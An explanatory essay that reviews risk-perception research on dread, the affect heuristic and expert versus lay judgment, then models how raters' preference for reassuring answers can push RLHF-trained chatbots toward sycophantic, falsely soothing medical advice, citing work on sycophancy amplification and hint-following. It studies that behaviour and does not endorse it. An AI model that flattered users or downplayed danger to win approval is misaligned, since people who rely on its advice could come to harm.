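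The standard example is driving. In *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981), Ola Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with that of the other participants. He found that 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes placed themselves in the safer half of the group. Only half of any group can be in its safer half, so at least 38% of the Americans and 27% of the Swedes overrated themselves, if they all meant the same thing by safe driving. They may not have, since a cautious driver and a quick-reacting one can each claim to be safer by their own standard.

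Frank McKenna tested in 1993 whether this optimism is general or depends on being in control. Drivers rated their chance of a crash as lower than average when they imagined themselves driving, but not when they imagined being passengers. General optimism would have lowered both estimates. In 2002 Cynthia Klein and Marie Helweg-Larsen pooled earlier studies and found the same association for other hazards. The more control people felt they had, the safer they thought they were compared with others.

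This optimism extends to illness. According to *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* (1985), most people think they are less likely than others to have a heart attack, and that they are safer with power tools. Slovic warns there that such confidence is dangerous because feeling in control can make a risky technology riskier. Exercise and a good diet give a person some long-term control over heart disease, but none over a heart attack that has already begun. If he asks a chatbot about a tight chest, an answer that emphasizes breathing exercises and rest may strengthen an unjustified feeling of control.

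### Flying and driving after September 2001

The best-known claim that dread has caused deaths concerns the months after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, when many Americans avoided flying. Driving the same distance is much more dangerous. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. He estimated that 353 additional people died because they or others drove instead of flying, more than the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the analysis to a full year and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

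The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon adjusted for trends, weather and road conditions, and in 2009 they estimated 327 additional road deaths a *month* in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in total. Their estimate differs from Gigerenzer's because each depends on an assumption about how many people would have died without the attacks. About 42,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, or 10,500 every three months, so Gigerenzer's 353 is an increase of only about 3%. A small change in the assumed baseline can double or eliminate it.

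Researchers also dispute the cause. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that the increase in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, where people had not driven unusually far but more drivers were impaired by alcohol or drugs. They attributed the deaths to stress from the attacks. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in 2012 with a state-by-state analysis, which showed that deaths had risen most where driving had risen most, and that driving had risen most where there were many highways and cars. Being close to New York mattered too, but less.

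Even if people did drive instead of flying, dread may not have been the only reason. Airlines had cut flights, and security checks made short trips slower. The switch to driving probably caused some deaths, but it is uncertain how many, and how many of those were due to fear.

In the 2013 ratings, commercial aviation had the second-highest score on the dread factor, but participants rated its overall risk at 34, compared with 50 for motor vehicles. People who dread flying therefore don't necessarily think driving is safe. They can rank the two risks correctly in a survey and still feel worse on a plane.

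### The affect heuristic

Psychologists use "affect" for the good or bad feeling a person attaches to something. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people consult this feeling when they judge a hazard, because that is easier than weighing the evidence. If so, people who like nuclear power will judge it both safer and more useful than people who dislike it do. Actual risks and benefits, however, should, if anything, rise together, because people tend to ban or abandon dangerous activities that bring little benefit.

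If feelings are a shortcut, people should rely on them more when they are in a hurry. Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and solar power. About half could take as long as they liked, and the others had 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who saw more benefit also saw less risk. The average correlation between perceived risk and benefit was −0.12 without a time limit and −0.37 with one. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07 to −0.71. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student across items, the average was −0.33 without the limit and −0.45 with it, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Raters who work quickly through pairs of answers may also rely more on feeling, though how quickly they work varies.

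A second experiment tested cause and effect. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each that covered only risks or only benefits, and rated everything again. Some read that nuclear power had a good safety record and that federal regulators watched every plant, with no mention of its benefits. These students lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02.

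The pattern was less consistent for individuals. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23%, and did not change in the rest.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. Reading that a technology was risky lowered ratings of its benefits by an average of 1.01 points, and reading that it was safe raised them by 0.74. Reading that it was beneficial lowered ratings of its risk by 0.62, but reading that it had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. Two of the three low-benefit texts had also failed to raise perceived risk in 2000. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about risk may provoke stronger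 feelings than information about benefits, or that people understand that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

The replication is strong evidence that information about either risk or benefit changes judgments of the other. It is still unclear whether feelings cause the change, because neither team measured the feelings that the texts provoked. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, in which case the two questions partly measure the same judgment. They did measure general mood among the American participants, and the link between perceived risk and benefit was somewhat stronger in people in a more pleasant mood.

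Whatever its mechanism, this effect could also occur when people ask a chatbot for advice. An answer about a herbal supplement might describe better sleep and more energy without mentioning safety. If people respond to it as they did to the texts about natural gas and nuclear power, they will see the supplement as less risky, even though the answer gave them no reason to think it safer. Nobody in these experiments was deciding whether to take anything, so the size of the effect in such a case is unknown.

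### Why averages can hide the link

Finucane and colleagues list the 1978 study by Fischhoff's team among those in which people saw less risk where they saw more benefit. But Fischhoff's team reported little systematic relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit, and Fox-Glassman and Weber found none. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, however, found a very strong inverse relationship within individuals.

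These results are compatible because an inverse relationship in each person's ratings shows up in the averages only where people share their likes and dislikes. Suppose one person likes nuclear power and hates cars, and rates nuclear power 2 for risk and 8 for benefit, and cars 8 for risk and 2 for benefit. Another person has the opposite tastes and gives the opposite ratings. Each person's ratings show a perfect inverse relationship, but the averages are all 5 and show none. In Finucane's experiment the averages did show a strong inverse relationship, partly because nearly everyone disapproved of cigarettes and approved of solar power, though it remained when the researchers left those two out.

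The design of the 1978 study and its 2013 replication also made the link harder to see. Different people judged risk and benefit, so the researchers couldn't compare the two judgments within one person. They also told each group to ignore the quality it wasn't rating. And the list included surgery, firefighting and police work, which almost everybody regards as both dangerous and valuable.

A short list of hazards also makes correlations harder to detect. In 2022 the psychologist Chris Chambers approved the plan for a new replication of the 1978 study and published the reviews with it, in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*. One reviewer, Toby Wise, pointed out that when ratings are averaged for each hazard, the ability to detect a correlation depends on the number of hazards, however many people take part. With the 14 hazards in the plan, the researchers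 could reliably detect only a strong correlation, of around 0.7. Wise recommended using more hazards and fewer participants, or a statistical model that uses each person's ratings without averaging them.

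## Whether experts judge risk better and whether lay judgments are mistakes

People who rate nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles may be wrong about how many people each one kills, an error that specialists could correct. They may instead care about something that the death toll leaves out, in which case it is less clear that anything needs correcting.

### Fifteen experts and thirty hazards

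For *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked three groups of laypeople and 15 people who worked in risk assessment to rate the risk of death across American society from each of 30 activities and technologies, again with the least risky item at 10. The laypeople were League members, students, and members of the Active Club, a community-service organization for business and professional people. The experts included a geographer, an economist, a lawyer and a biochemist.

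The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) gives the correlations between annual deaths and each group's ratings. These correlations appear here beside each group's ranking of nuclear power.

| Group | Correlation with annual deaths | Rank of nuclear power for risk, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 | 20 |
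| League members | 0.62 | 1 |
| Active Club members | 0.56 | 8 |
| Students | 0.50 | 1 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Annual deaths therefore account for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25% to 38% of the variation in laypeople's.

The experts also considered police work and mountain climbing much less risky than laypeople did, and X-rays, surgery and swimming riskier. Yet all four groups gave similar answers on the nine scales for qualities such as dread and control. The experts agreed that nuclear power was involuntary and potentially catastrophic, but their risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from how dreaded and how lethal these groups thought each hazard was, and how many deaths they estimated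 it would cause in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

The experts spread their ratings over a much wider range than the lay groups did. Because the least risky item always got a 10, a wider range means higher numbers for nearly everything else. So the fact that the experts rated 26 of the 30 items higher than every lay group did doesn't necessarily mean they were more alarmed.

### Nine studies and one test of accuracy

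Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately.

This seems to contradict the studies, most of which reported large differences. Toxicologists, nuclear scientists and computer scientists, for example, generally saw less risk in their own fields than the public did. Rowe and Wright object that the specialists also differed from the public in social and demographic traits that are associated with different views of risk. If a panel of engineers contains more men than the comparison group, and men tend to rate hazards lower, the panel will give lower ratings even if its training makes no difference.

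Only the study with 15 experts tested which group was more accurate. In the others, a toxicologist who rated pesticides as safer than the public did might have been better informed or merely complacent. Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could have expert knowledge of mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. They also point out that the researchers asked for ratings of "risk" and then marked them against death tolls, without making that standard clear to the laypeople. Someone who knew every death toll could still have scored 0.5 by counting other things as part of risk.

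These criticisms show that the evidence for expert superiority was thin, but not that experts judge risk no better than laypeople. Showing that would require a study that asked both groups for numerical estimates.

### Life underwriters

*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports such a study with life underwriters, who assess applicants for life insurance, and university students. Both groups estimated how likely people are to die of various conditions, and how likely someone who already has a condition is to die of it. The chief underwriter said the second kind of estimate captured the essence of his daily work.

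Overall, the underwriters judged the risks only slightly better than the students. Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order but overestimated the probabilities, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did significantly better when participants compared two conditions and said how many times deadlier one was, but both groups made the ratios too small, as Lichtenstein's participants had in 1978.

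The researchers think this is because underwriters seldom find out whether they were right. Senior underwriters judge their juniors by how closely the juniors' assessments match their own. If an underwriter accepts a poor risk, the customer may not die until 20 years into a 25-year policy. Weather forecasters, by contrast, learn the next day whether it rained, and their probabilities are among the most accurate found in any profession.

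Wright and his co-authors use "learnability" to mean how far a task gives people the information they need to improve. Experience alone isn't enough for people to improve. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet in one study they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people did, perhaps because they had no reason to keep track. People's decisions can also affect whether they learn the outcome. A doctor who sends a patient with chest pain home may never hear that he had a heart attack, but if she keeps him in hospital, tests will soon show his condition.

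Rare hazards are the hardest to learn to judge. In the early 1990s, British experts had almost no evidence about whether people could catch "mad cow disease" from beef, and they predicted the later deaths poorly. Politicians nevertheless quoted their predictions selectively to reassure a frightened public.

### Reviewers who disagree about the same project

Experts may also disagree with one another about hazards that have little history. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, studied how people judge whether someone could misuse biological research to cause serious harm. They used four projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One project used insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria. Eighteen experienced reviewers and 49 students each assessed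 up to four projects, using questions adapted from US government guidance.

For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. The researchers expected experts to agree with each other more than students did, because experts share a body of knowledge. They found no evidence of this, but the groups were small. On average, two experts who reviewed the same project agreed on only 60% of the eight possible precautions. Experts' estimates of how much of today's synthetic biology could be misused in this way ranged from 3% to 100%.

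Two of the eight experts who considered whether the team should stop the insect project said it should. American institutions use panels of at least five people for such reviews. If a quarter of all experts would stop the project, the chance that a random panel of five includes none of them is (1 − 0.25)⁵, or about 24%. Whether anyone proposes stopping it would then depend partly on who is on the panel.

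The study probably overstates disagreement in real reviews because the researchers chose projects that were neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous, and the reviewers worked alone and couldn't question the teams. Nobody knows the true risk of these projects, so the results can't show who judged it better.

Some of the disagreement may not have been about facts. The largest gap between the groups was over a project to make psilocybin, a hallucinogen, in bacteria. Experts rated its risk 1.8 on average, and students rated it 3.5. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as the kind of misuse they were supposed to assess. If so, more data about psilocybin wouldn't have brought their ratings together.

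### A broader question than deaths

In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, Margolis describes the prevailing explanation for conflicts between experts and the public before proposing a different one. On this view, experts consider a narrow range of measurable consequences, while ordinary people also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether the authorities have earned their trust, and what will happen to future generations. Laypeople's ratings would then look inaccurate only because researchers compare them with the answer to a narrower question.

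This is hard to apply to the study with 15 experts, because the researchers asked participants for the risk of dying. Laypeople who let consent or dread affect their answers were not quite answering that question, but they may have found it hard to leave out things they normally count as part of risk.

Experts' estimates may be wrong, which *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives as another reason not to dismiss public fear of nuclear power as irrational. Experts once irradiated children's enlarged tonsils and let people watch atomic bomb tests at close range. The paper also describes a test in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If their confidence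 had been justified and their errors independent, the chance of this would have been one in 128.

### What Americans want the government to prevent

Friedman's survey of 3,000 Americans, in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, is the best test of whether people's priorities come from mistaken beliefs about how many people each risk kills. It covered 100 risks, including every one that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015 and possible catastrophes such as nuclear war. Each respondent saw 60 random pairs of risks. For some pairs, they chose which risk they thought killed more Americans. For others, they chose which was more unfair to its victims, which the government had more responsibility to reduce, or which it should spend more on reducing. A risk's score on each question was the share of its comparisons in which respondents chose it.

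The respondents knew fairly well which risks killed more people. They chose correctly in 72% of pairs, and their combined ranking correlated at 0.82 with actual deaths on a logarithmic scale. But this knowledge had little to do with what they wanted the government to do. With the other scores held constant, a risk that won 10 percentage points more of the comparisons on unfairness won about four points more of those on spending. The same difference on government responsibility went with 3.4 points more on spending, and on perceived harm with only 1.1 points more, which was not statistically significant.

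Respondents ranked terrorism 51st for harm, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but third for spending. They considered it more unfair to its victims than anything except child abuse. Friedman compares its victims with motorcyclists, who are far more likely to die but have accepted the danger.

Friedman's results fit the idea that people care about more than deaths, but some of the association may come from the survey's wording, since saying that the government is responsible for reducing a risk is close to saying that it should spend money on it. Friedman replies that the two can differ, because respondents ranked nuclear war first for government responsibility but only 21st for spending. The survey was also correlational, and he acknowledges that people might call a risk unfair to justify a policy they already support.

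Like Pachur's rankings, these comparisons can miss large errors in the numbers people have in mind, and such errors could still affect how people would divide a budget. Deaths also had some bearing on the respondents' priorities, since they put cancer and heart disease at the top of the spending list.

### Sunstein and Kahan

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that many public fears are errors. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of Slovic's work, concluded that people make many mistakes in thinking about risk. In a 2005 book with nearly the same title, Sunstein proposed giving more power over risk regulation to expert agencies insulated from politics. His opponents at the Cultural Cognition Project (2016) wrote that he blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and expected experts to reason more slowly and deliberately.

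Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) replied in *Fear of Democracy* that people's views of danger depend on their cultural worldview, meaning their picture of a good society. Someone who distrusts big business, for example, may readily believe that an industrial chemical causes cancer, while someone who values free enterprise may doubt it. If so, a dispute about the chemical is partly a dispute about business. *Fear of Democracy* objects that expert cost-benefit analysis conceals this second dispute and so detaches the law from the kind of society people want. The paper concedes that it is difficult to design procedures that are both rational and respectful of different worldviews.

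Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, answered that worldviews affect beliefs about danger through faulty reasoning, so they are not an alternative explanation to it. People pick up factual beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments influence what they think is true. On this account, a person who distrusts business has a legitimate opinion about business but an unreliable belief about how dangerous a chemical is. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, responded that worldviews pervade experts' assessments too, and that a democracy cannot simply dismiss popular fears as errors of reasoning.

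Friedman's survey weakens Sunstein's claim that the public's priorities come from not knowing which dangers are larger. But Sunstein is right that a moral commitment is not evidence about whether a chemical causes cancer. Kahan's side has a stronger argument about how to respond once the risk is known, since an expert who knows how many people a chemical kills has no special authority on how much worse it is to be poisoned by a neighbor's factory than by one's own cigarettes.

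### What data can and cannot correct

A workable way to tell a factual error from a value judgment is to ask whether accurate figures would change the person's mind. Suppose someone thinks botulism kills more Americans than lightning does. Death records show otherwise, and a person who accepts them should give up the belief. Suppose someone else knows that motorcycle crashes kill far more Americans than terrorists do, but still wants the government to put terrorism first because its victims never agreed to the danger. Death records can't refute that preference, so anyone who disagrees with it would need moral arguments.

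The test is imperfect because people often interpret new facts to fit what they already believe. Slovic and his co-authors note in *Facts vs. Fears* that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, some people concluded that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others concluded that the safety systems worked. So a person who rejects the figures may still be making a factual error.

Many judgments about risk reflect both factual errors and values. In a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, experts ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, near the top of 31 environmental problems. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* reports that in polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution such as radon much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. Some people may not have known that radon causes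 lung cancer. Others may have thought a company contaminating a town was worse than a naturally occurring gas.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a company plans to store chemical waste near her house. She thinks the waste will kill her and asks whether she should sell the house. She also says she has never tested her basement for radon and doesn't see the point. Suppose her lifetime chance of a fatal cancer would be one in 100,000 from the waste and one in 200 from the radon (these figures are invented). She is wrong that the waste is the greater danger, since the radon is 500 times as likely to kill her. But she isn't mistaken to be angry that the company would profit while she bears the risk.

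The two sides' arguments suggest different ways to train a chatbot, though neither side was writing about chatbots. Sunstein's argument would favor rewarding answers that follow the best estimates of risk. The model would be rewarded for telling her that the waste is very unlikely to harm her and that she should test for radon this week, even if raters preferred a reply that echoed her alarm. In his view, training on the raters' choices would teach the model to repeat their mistake.

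Kahan and Slovic would also let the model give her the figures, since they don't claim that worldviews change how many people die. But they would object to a reward based only on expected deaths. They would want the model to acknowledge that she may reasonably oppose a risk that others impose on her, and perhaps to explain how she can challenge the company's permit. They would also want it to say who made the estimates and what they chose to count. If raters preferred this answer to one that only compared probabilities, Kahan and Slovic would see that preference as reflecting a value that training should preserve.

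A developer could satisfy much of both arguments with a reply that gives the figures, recommends the radon test and leaves the question of fairness to the woman. Raters' choices between the two answers are harder to use as training data. A rater who prefers the alarmed reply may believe the false number, share her objection, or both, and the recorded preference is the same in each case.

The dispute hardly matters for the man with the tight chest. He presumably wants to survive, and no company or government is imposing the danger on him. He needs to know how likely a heart attack is and what to do about it, so a rater who chooses the soothing answer because the danger seems remote is making a factual mistake.

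## How a rater's feeling of safety becomes a model's reward

Training averages over raters, so one rater's mistake about a tight chest does little damage by itself. But training also pushes the model toward whatever the average rater preferred, so if raters share even a modest preference for soothing answers, the model can end up giving them almost every time. Simple algebra shows when this makes advice more dangerous. Researchers have also measured biases in reward models, but mostly toward flattery, length or confidence, not toward reassurance about danger.

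### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually connect raters' choices to a reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let S be the soothing answer to the man with the tight chest, U the urgent one, and *r*(S) and *r*(U) their rewards. Then

P(S preferred to U) = σ(*r*(S) − *r*(U))

P is the probability that a rater picks the soothing answer. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It is defined as σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), where exp(−*x*) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. If the two rewards are equal, raters pick each answer half the time. If the soothing answer's reward is higher by 2, they pick it 88% of the time, and if it is higher by 4, they pick it 98% of the time.

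Developers use the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from raters' choices. If 70% of raters prefer the soothing answer, the reward gap that reproduces their choices is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.847. The gap is the same whatever their reasons for preferring it. Only the gap matters, because adding 10 to both rewards would not change the predicted choices.

### Turning scores into behavior

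If training against these scores works perfectly, the language model ends up giving each answer *y* with probability

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here π₀(*y*) is the probability that the starting model gives answer *y* to the same message, and *r*(*y*) is the answer's reward. β (beta) is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a smaller β lets training shift the model further toward high-reward answers. *Z* is the sum of π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

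Suppose the starting model gives the soothing and urgent answers equally often, and 70% of raters prefer the soothing one. With β at 1, the trained model gives the soothing answer 70% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.5, it does so 84% of the time. With β at 0.2, it does so 99% of the time, so the man would almost never get the urgent answer, even though 30% of raters preferred it.

Suppose also that 20 of every 1,000 people who get the soothing answer leave an emergency untreated, compared with 5 of every 1,000 who get the urgent answer, because a few ignore it. The starting model then causes or permits an average of 12.5 missed emergencies per 1,000 conversations. After training, the number is about 17.7 with β at 0.5 and 19.8 with β at 0.2. All these figures are invented, but they show how the result depends on the raters:

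| Raters who prefer the soothing answer | Missed emergencies per 1,000, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.5 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 55% | 13.3 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 70% | 15.5 | 17.7 | 19.8 |

When most raters prefer the urgent answer, the same procedure makes the model safer, and harder training makes it safer still. But even with only a 55% majority for the soothing answer, hard training raises missed emergencies well above the starting point.

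The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the soothing answer only 1% of the time, training on the 70% majority would raise that to about 5% with β at 0.5, but to 41% with β at 0.2. A model that already usually sends people with chest pain to hospital is therefore fairly well protected against training on biased choices when β is higher, but much less so when β is lower.

### When felt safety raises harm

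With more than two possible answers, it helps to split the reward into two parts:

*r* = −*H* + *B*

*H* is the true expected harm from following an answer, and *B* is the extra approval an answer gets because it makes people feel safe. If *B* were zero, raters would penalize answers exactly in proportion to their harm, and training could only reduce harm.

Let *t* stand for 1/β, the pressure that training applies. It starts at zero, where the model is unchanged. If the pressure rises slightly, the formula for π(*y*) implies that each answer's probability changes at the rate π(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *r̄*), where *r̄* is the model's current average reward. Answers with above-average rewards become more common and the others become rarer. Multiplying each rate by the answer's harm and adding up gives the rate at which average harm changes:

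Σ π(*y*) × *H*(*y*) × (*r*(*y*) − *r̄*) = Cov(*H*, *r*)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Substituting −*H* + *B* for *r* gives

rate of change of expected harm = Cov(*H*, *B*) − Var(*H*)

Var(*H*), the variance of harm, measures how much the answers differ in how dangerous they are. It has a minus sign because raters penalize harm, and that penalty reduces expected harm more when the answers differ more. Expected harm rises only if Cov(*H*, *B*) is larger than Var(*H*), which means that approval from felt safety must rise by more than one unit, on average, for each extra unit of harm.

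The two-answer example can serve as a check. To put harm and reward in the same units, let one unit of reward equal 10 missed emergencies per 1,000 answers. The soothing answer then has a harm of 2 and the urgent one 0.5. Since the soothing answer's total reward is 0.847 higher despite 1.5 more units of harm, its *B* must be 2.347 higher. If the model starts by giving each answer half the time, Var(*H*) is 0.56 and Cov(*H*, *B*) is 0.88. Harm therefore rises at first by 0.32 units, or about 3.2 missed emergencies per 1,000 answers, for each unit of pressure. A different conversion between harm and reward would change *B* but not this result, because the raters' choices fix the difference in total reward.

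Soothing answers can get extra approval for making people feel safe and still lose to urgent ones. If the gap in *B* were 1 instead of 2.347, the soothing answer's total reward would be 0.5 lower than the urgent answer's. About 62% of raters would choose the urgent answer, and training would still reduce missed emergencies, though more slowly than if felt safety had played no part.

It also doesn't matter if every answer to a message gets the same bonus. If both answers began with the same sympathetic sentence, *B* would rise equally for both, and the extra factor would cancel because it appears in both the numerator and *Z*. The bonus is dangerous only when a model can increase it by giving worse advice.

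One weakness of this derivation is that *B* is whatever remains after subtracting true harm from the reward, so it includes approval for length, formatting and politeness as well as felt safety. It also includes raters' errors about the hazard, because they can only penalize the harm they perceive. If raters underestimate how often chest tightness is caused by a heart attack, they penalize the soothing answer too little, which has the same effect as giving it a bonus.

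Fear can also meet the condition. Suppose someone asks whether to fly or drive to a city 1,000 miles away, and raters who dread flying prefer the answer that recommends driving. That answer has the higher expected harm and also gets the extra approval, so Cov(*H*, *B*) is positive. If this covariance exceeds Var(*H*), training will increase expected deaths by making the model recommend driving more often.

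### More raters and the same bias

If a company hires more raters to make its ratings more reliable, it will measure their preference for the soothing answer more precisely but won't reduce it. If the true share who prefer that answer is 70%, the share in a sample of 100 raters will usually be within about 9 percentage points of that, and in a sample of 10,000 within about 1 point. With more raters, the estimated reward gap tends to get closer to its true value of 0.847 rather than to zero.

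Each rater's judgment combines the actual difference in harm, a bias that raters share, and the rater's own errors. Averaging over *n* independent raters shrinks the typical size of the personal errors by a factor of √*n* but doesn't change the shared bias. People in the hazard surveys differed widely as individuals, but their average rankings hardly changed in 35 years. If raters are similar, averaging their choices would cancel many individual fears and keep the shared ones.

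Some inconsistency between raters is also systematic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Using fewer raters would reverse some close verdicts by chance, but they report that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction. Collecting more ratings of the same kind wouldn't remove such an error.

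They also point out that raters can disagree about what "helpful" means. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who takes it to mean supportive could choose the soothing answer every time and pass any test of consistency.

### The formal analysis of sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same covariance rule for how often a model agrees with a user's false belief, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat without exercise. The paper replaces *H* with a number that is 1 if the answer agrees and 0 if it corrects the user. Early in training, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The paper also proves an exact version for any amount of pressure: the total change in a behavior equals that behavior's covariance with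 exp(*r*/β) under the starting model, divided by *Z*.

The analysis assumes unlimited preference data, so it also shows that more data would not remove a bias that raters share. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The reward model then accurately represents the raters' preferences, including their bias.

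Shapira and colleagues' condition predicts whether agreement will increase, but it does not divide the reward into harm and felt safety. Agreement can be harmless, as when a model agrees with a user who is wrong about a film's release date. Dividing the reward accounts for the harm of each answer, *H*, and shows how much extra approval it takes to outweigh the raters' dislike of harm. But *H* is much harder to measure than agreement, since someone would have to know what happens to people who follow each answer.

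Several of their counterexamples also apply to soothing answers. Soothing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than urgent ones. This happens if raters prefer 95% of the soothing answers by 60 to 40, but the other 5% are so bad that raters choose them only once in 10,000 comparisons. Gentle training would then make soothing answers rarer. Raters' choices may also be circular, or otherwise impossible to represent with a single score per answer. In that case, the average reward can favor correction even though the log-odds favor agreement.

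Hard training can reverse the effect of gentle training. Suppose every soothing answer has a reward of 1. Nine in ten urgent answers are blunt and have a reward of 0, but one in ten kindly tells the man to call an ambulance and sit down while he waits, and has a reward of 3. The average urgent answer scores only 0.3, so if soothing and urgent answers start out equally common, gentle training (β = 2) raises the share of soothing answers to about 55%. Harder training (β = 0.5) lowers it to 15%, because the kind, urgent answer becomes the usual one. Hard training can also turn an early fall in soothing answers into a rise, if a rare and especially comforting piece of bad advice has the highest reward. The condition on Cov(*H*, *B*) is therefore reliable only for the start of training. Under strong pressure, the result depends on which answers have the highest rewards.

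Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three public reward models trained on human choices. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, as the theory predicts.

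These percentages may partly reflect style. The instructions for agreeing responses may have made their tone more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. The reward models also favored correction for most questions.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, because that person holds the mistaken belief. This adds to the worry behind Schulman's question about who should rate, since a frightened man may not only hope that it's just stress but also believe it.

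Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop agreement from becoming more common than in the starting model. In the two-answer example, the penalty on the soothing answer would be 0.847. This would restore the model's original even split between the two answers and bring missed emergencies back to 12.5 per 1,000, but no lower. Applying the penalty would also require a reliable way to detect false reassurance during training.

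### A test during real training

Real training only approximates the trained-policy formula. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, tested a more general form of the covariance rule on language models. This form is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. At each step, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and ω (omega), an answer's new probability divided by its old one.

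Researchers trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the model was rewarded only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the hint. In some training runs the hints were right 90% of the time, and in others as rarely as 10% of the time. They then checked how often wrong hints swayed the model on 512 test questions.

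Models whose training hints were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models whose hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, ended up ignoring them, as did models trained without hints. The covariance rule accounted for these changes with an average error below 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the model follows every hint.

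No rater in this experiment preferred agreement. Following the hint became common because it often accompanied correct answers. A model could learn to reassure everyone in the same way, because most people who worry about a symptom turn out to be fine. This could happen even if the model were rewarded only for being right, as judged by what happened afterwards. The claim about reassurance is an inference from a very small model doing arithmetic, and the rule explains changes between two known stages of training but can't forecast a whole training run.

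### Biases in reward models

Real reward models have many biases unrelated to harm. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among the features that can raise a score regardless of how helpful the answer is. These would all count in *B*.

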